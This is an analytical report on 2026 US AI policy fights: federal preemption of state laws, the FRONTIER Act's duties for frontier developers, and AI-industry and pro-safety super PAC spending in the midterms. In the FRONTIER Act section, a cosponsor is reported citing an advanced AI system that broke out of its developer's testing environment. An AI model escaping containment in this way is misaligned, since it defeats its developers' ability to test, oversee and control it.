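AFTF next joined a campaign that others had organized, through a January 2026 letter from Americans for Prosperity that had 43 signers. Americans for Prosperity is the main political group in Koch's network, so AFTF was now working openly with part of the alliance that Politico had described two years earlier.

Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) does not specify which state laws Congress should override, or for how long. It argues that without federal coordination, a few states could set national standards by default. This is a reasonable concern about democracy, because a company that changes its product to satisfy California will often sell the same product in Ohio, where nobody voted for California's legislature. The same concern would apply to a modest law that imposed very little cost.

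On March 20, the White House released a framework for national AI legislation. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes it as a set of nonbinding recommendations to Congress, covering child safety, free speech and workforce training as well as preemption. The framework sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that earlier White House documents laid out strategy, while this one explicitly asked Congress to legislate.

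Americans for Prosperity, AFTF and 30 other signers supported the framework in a March 24 letter published by Independent Women (2026). All but four had also signed the January letter. They wrote that the president had delivered the framework "today", although it was four days old, so the organizers had probably drafted the letter for release day. This suggests a standing coalition that could prepare a response quickly. Siefring signed both letters for AFTF, but there is no evidence that he helped write either.

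### A softer tone

AFTF's language changed at about the time it began writing to Congress, before its 2026 essays. In March 2025 it was still complaining about "fear-mongers". Two months later, Metzger wrote to senators without such insults and assured them that preemption "does not limit legitimate oversight".

After the Senate vote, AFTF argued that nobody would expect each state to set its own standards for aviation safety or nuclear research. Those are odd examples for a group that opposes licensing and blames regulation for stalling nuclear power, because the federal government licenses pilots and reactors.

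Siefring went further in 2026, accepting safeguards against serious risks and writing that powerful systems "require clear rules, accountability, and transparency." Alliance for the Future also acknowledges "challenging trade-offs" in its essay on human-centered acceleration. But Siefring does not name a rule for developers that he would support, and he again warns that conflicting state laws could do harm. The group had become friendlier to regulation in general, but its main request to Congress had not changed.

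### The price of preemption in Congress

By mid-2026, the members of Congress working on preemption were proposing it alongside new federal duties. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In July they introduced a reworked part of it as the FRONTIER Act.

| | Moratorium, May 2025 | Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
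|---|---|---|---|
| What it would stop states from doing | Enforcing AI-specific laws | Regulating the development of AI models | Adding duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| How long | Ten years | Three years | No end date in Trahan's summary |
| New federal duties for developers | None | Public safety frameworks for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Duties that rise with a developer's size, including audits |

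Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have replaced frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors AI safeguards, objected that the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum.

More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the draft. They warned that companies would use the provision to challenge laws in court that Congress never meant to override (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*). For instance, a state law on models trained with child abuse material could count as regulating "development".

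The sponsors narrowed the bill's preemption of state law in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that states could still regulate how people and companies use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws. The bill covers any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California used in SB 1047 and SB 53. These developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.

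Larger developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years, would also need a public safety framework and an annual audit. A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would have to hire a federally licensed outside body to assess continually whether it was controlling catastrophic risk well enough. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final suspension order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding.

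Obernolte was now sponsoring emergency powers over models that might escape their developers' control. He had not completely reversed his 2024 position, because the bill licenses auditors rather than developers. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the bill, gave one reason for it in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026): an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

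This is an awkward bargain for AFTF because it would get a single national standard on catastrophic risk, but the government could fine a developer or suspend a model before anyone was harmed, which contradicts AFTF's principle of punishing only misuse. Small firms would also gain little from the preemption, which mainly stops states from adding duties for frontier developers. States could still regulate the use of AI, where a startup is most likely to meet conflicting rules. People concerned with AI safety were more enthusiastic. Capitol Releases quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

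The terms have since moved further from what AFTF wants. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of an updated bill with "floor preemption", which would let states such as California keep any law more protective than the federal one. Companies would then again face different rules in different states. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July version as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That version will expire with this Congress in January, when Democrats take control of the House.

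### The administration's position in December 2026

President Trump has relied on voluntary arrangements for the most advanced models. In June 2026 he signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and on September 29 the White House announced an accord of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

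In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On November 19, Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two statements can sound contradictory, but they are compatible if he means guardrails that companies accept voluntarily.

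AFTF would presumably find such an arrangement easier to accept than the FRONTIER Act, though outside safety audits make little sense if the evidence for the dangers is as weak as AFTF claimed in 2025. Voluntary commitments also don't override state laws, so AFTF still needs Congress or the courts to do that.

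## How do the AI super PACs differ, and have they worked?

Leading the Future wants Congress to pass much the same law as AFTF does, one that overrides state rules on AI, but it pursues this by trying to influence who is elected to Congress. It spent at least $34 million campaigning in the 2026 elections. Most of its candidates won their primaries, though many would probably have won without its help, and it lost the general election race on which it spent the most.

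### How Leading the Future works

The network launched in August 2025 and said it had $100 million. Its backers included a16z; Greg Brockman; the AI search company Perplexity; Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir; and Ron Conway, who had helped pay for Newsom's recall defense. Fortune (2025) reported that it would begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. All but Ohio have since passed safety laws for frontier models.

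Leading the Future passes much of its money to two other super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Molly White's newsletter Citation Needed notes that the network copies Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. Fairshake raises a very large fund, gives to friendly candidates in both parties, and attacks a few critics so visibly that other politicians take notice. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that $200 million in crypto money went into the 2024 elections, and that Congress then passed a law the industry wanted. The law might have passed without the spending, but AI companies may find the result encouraging.

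NOTUS explains that a nonprofit like the network's Build American AI can run advertisements criticizing a named candidate's record on AI, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote against". If it does, it has to tell the tax authorities only how much it raised in total. In 2025 Axios reported that Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by spring 2026. Leading the Future reported giving it $5 million in 2025, so if the plan went ahead, donors whose names are not public probably paid for much of it.

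### Pledges, receipts and spending

News reports often repeat the network's own fundraising totals, which are much higher than its super PACs' receipts. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but NOTUS found that the main committee had reported only $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Almost all of that came from four people who gave $12.5 million each: Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the a16z founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

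The committee received another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from a16z and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By then the network claimed more than $140 million. In July, Citation Needed counted $75.8 million for the three super PACs.

Part of the gap is probably donations to Build American AI, which do not appear in the super PACs' filings. Another part may be pledges, which donors don't always keep. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman called off a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. Transfers can also inflate the totals. Leading the Future sent $20 million to Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter of 2026, so adding up all three committees' receipts counts that money twice.

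The amount spent on reaching voters is even smaller. CNBC counted more than $24 million of spending on primaries by the end of June. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that general-election spending was about $10 million and that the network had just over $20 million left afterwards.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
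| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, a16z and the Brockmans | Anthropic, to the nonprofit only |
| What it said it had raised | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| What it had spent by the end of June 2026 | Over $24 million | $20 million |
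| General-election spending by October 26 | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |

It is also hard to tell which firms Leading the Future has paid. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. American Mission reported paying one of them $17.4 million for services ranging from consulting to making and placing advertisements.

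In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint alleging that this breaks the rule that campaigns must disclose which consultants, pollsters and advertisers they pay. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The FEC has not ruled, and in late October it had too few members to act on complaints.

AFTF's budget is unknown, but a group that small could hardly match the $8 million Leading the Future spent on a single primary. The two have no known staff or financial links. Citation Needed uses campaign filings and transfer records to identify members of the network, and it does not list AFTF. AFTF and Build American AI both signed two preemption letters, which doesn't show that the groups coordinated, though they could share a donor without the public knowing.

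### The opposing network

Public First formed a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Two former members of Congress run it: Brad Carson, a Democrat who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican. It favors stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to preempt state laws, though Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if the federal government adopted a comprehensive approach.

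Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in early 2026 on condition that the group spend it on educating the public about AI policy rather than on elections. But with that money covering education, the group can put more of its other money into campaigns. It gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Public First Action does not have to disclose where that money came from, so voters know less about who pays for its campaigning than about who pays for Leading the Future's.

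Citation Needed also mentions critics who suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its own business. AFTF made the same complaint about regulatory capture in its manifesto, and the complaint fits Anthropic better than it fits the companies that fund the other side.

Leading the Future had a large head start, but advocates of regulation caught up. Curi reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October. One donor, the crypto investor Jacob Eliosoff, said he got involved because he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising and feared that politicians would be too scared to speak. In June, Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days, which its organizers credited to a backlash against the industry's spending (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). The organizers have an interest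 in that explanation, but it is consistent with Eliosoff's reason for getting involved.

### The Bores race

Leading the Future concentrated its attacks on Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district. Bores helped write the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier models. By July the network had spent about $8 million opposing Democrats, nearly all of it against Bores, and nothing opposing Republicans.

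Before signing the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties, which brought it closer to California's SB 53. Leading the Future says it supports this final version, but it still opposed Bores for having pushed a stricter one. AFTF holds that the law should punish only misuse. Leading the Future's position is more moderate, since it accepted a law that regulates developers before anyone has done harm.

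Public First spent more to help Bores than Leading the Future spent against him, about $15 million compared with $8.1 million, according to Stan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the Intercept investigation (Sledge, 2026), reports a total of $21.3 million for the two networks, which would make Public First's share closer to $13 million. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher by a few thousand votes.

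Leading the Future kept its main target out of Congress. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* points out that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. If the aim was to elect a representative who would vote for lighter rules, the spending achieved very little.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him close to winning the seat. Calvin also noticed that the network did not celebrate the result. When Axios asked about it, Josh Vlasto, a leader of the network, said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails."

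Calvin opposes the network, and he leaves out the $13 million or more from Public First, which could also explain much of the rise. Even if he is right about the backlash, $8 million of attacks could still have lost Bores the last few thousand votes he needed. I don't think anyone can say who would have won without the outside money.

The attack was also meant to frighten other politicians. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that policymakers may fear angering an industry that is likely to spend again. But on the same day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia won a Utah state senate primary after openly criticizing AI money. The White House had earlier pressed Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill.

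### What the win rate leaves out

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, two were still waiting for theirs, and Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Public First's candidates had won all their races except the one in Manhattan.

A group can produce a record like this by backing candidates who are likely to win anyway. If 26 candidates each have a 95 percent chance of winning without help, about 25 will win. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the money, so the best evidence of its effect comes from races that could have gone either way.

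In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White writes that Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to the losing side.

Leading the Future sometimes backed favorites too. In west Texas, American Mission stayed out of the first round of a Republican primary, then spent $579,000 on Tom Sell, who had led that round with 40 percent of the vote, more than twice any rival's share. Chris Gober's race for an open seat near Austin is better evidence that the money can help, because American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting him. Sledge found that most of the two networks' primary money went to races where the result was in doubt, although the Manhattan race accounts for much of that money.

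The network's advertisement for Gober called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention AI. Most advertisements from the AI super PACs, including the groups that favor regulation, also avoided the subject, so the network's wins don't show that voters like its policies.

### November

The two networks became much more cautious after the primaries. By late October, they had spent $50.7 million on primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Contested general-election races had received 5 percent of their direct spending.

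Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centers and AI. In a poll of likely voters in three Midwestern states, about three-quarters said support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to vote for a candidate. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that wants tougher rules, commissioned the poll, so readers should treat the exact figure with some caution. But Leading the Future finished the election with $20 million unspent, which suggests that it held back for reasons other than a lack of money.

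Its one large risk was in South Carolina, where, Stan reports, its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who had taken over her late brother Lindsey Graham's seat in July. Graham said in a debate that "we need to build data centers". *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and that an advertisement from a group supporting Andrews claimed that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign". Graham's opponents used the industry's support against her, and Andrews won the election.

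Graham might have lost even without the AI industry's money, since Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas and Kansas that night. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named other issues, such as the cost of living.

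A candidate backed by a super PAC could also win a primary and then lose in November. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout in a Republican primary in North Carolina. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against Buckhout, who lost the general election. White also lists several defeats for Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group separate from both AFTF and Leading the Future.

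Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It had spent $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, who lost. But it had also spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, and Marques lost in November. The Democratic victory helps Public First's cause, but the group can take little credit for it, because it had put only $1.1 million into the general election by a week before the vote.

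### Leading the Future's case for itself

Leading the Future says it aims to build a coalition. In October it told Curi that an AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety and the benefits of AI has to work with both parties. By then it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, has spoken of "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions."

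By that standard, spending on safe seats makes sense, because a member who holds one may stay in Congress for decades. Sledge notes that a few allies who can block a bill may be as useful as allies who can pass one. Spending on a candidate who didn't need the help is low-risk and can also buy goodwill, but it doesn't prove that the candidate will vote differently. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the groups mostly choose people who already agree with them.

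The Democrats the network supports are less certain to vote for light regulation. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) reports that Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, whom the super PAC endorsed in May, had all said AI needs to be regulated. They may still prefer one federal law to many state laws, which is the network's main request.

Roberts also warned that new members may have little influence, and that a lot depends on which party controls the House. Leading the Future backed more Republicans than Democrats, and Democrats will have the majority in January. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stricter bill than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, and thinks members will be less afraid of the industry's super PACs.
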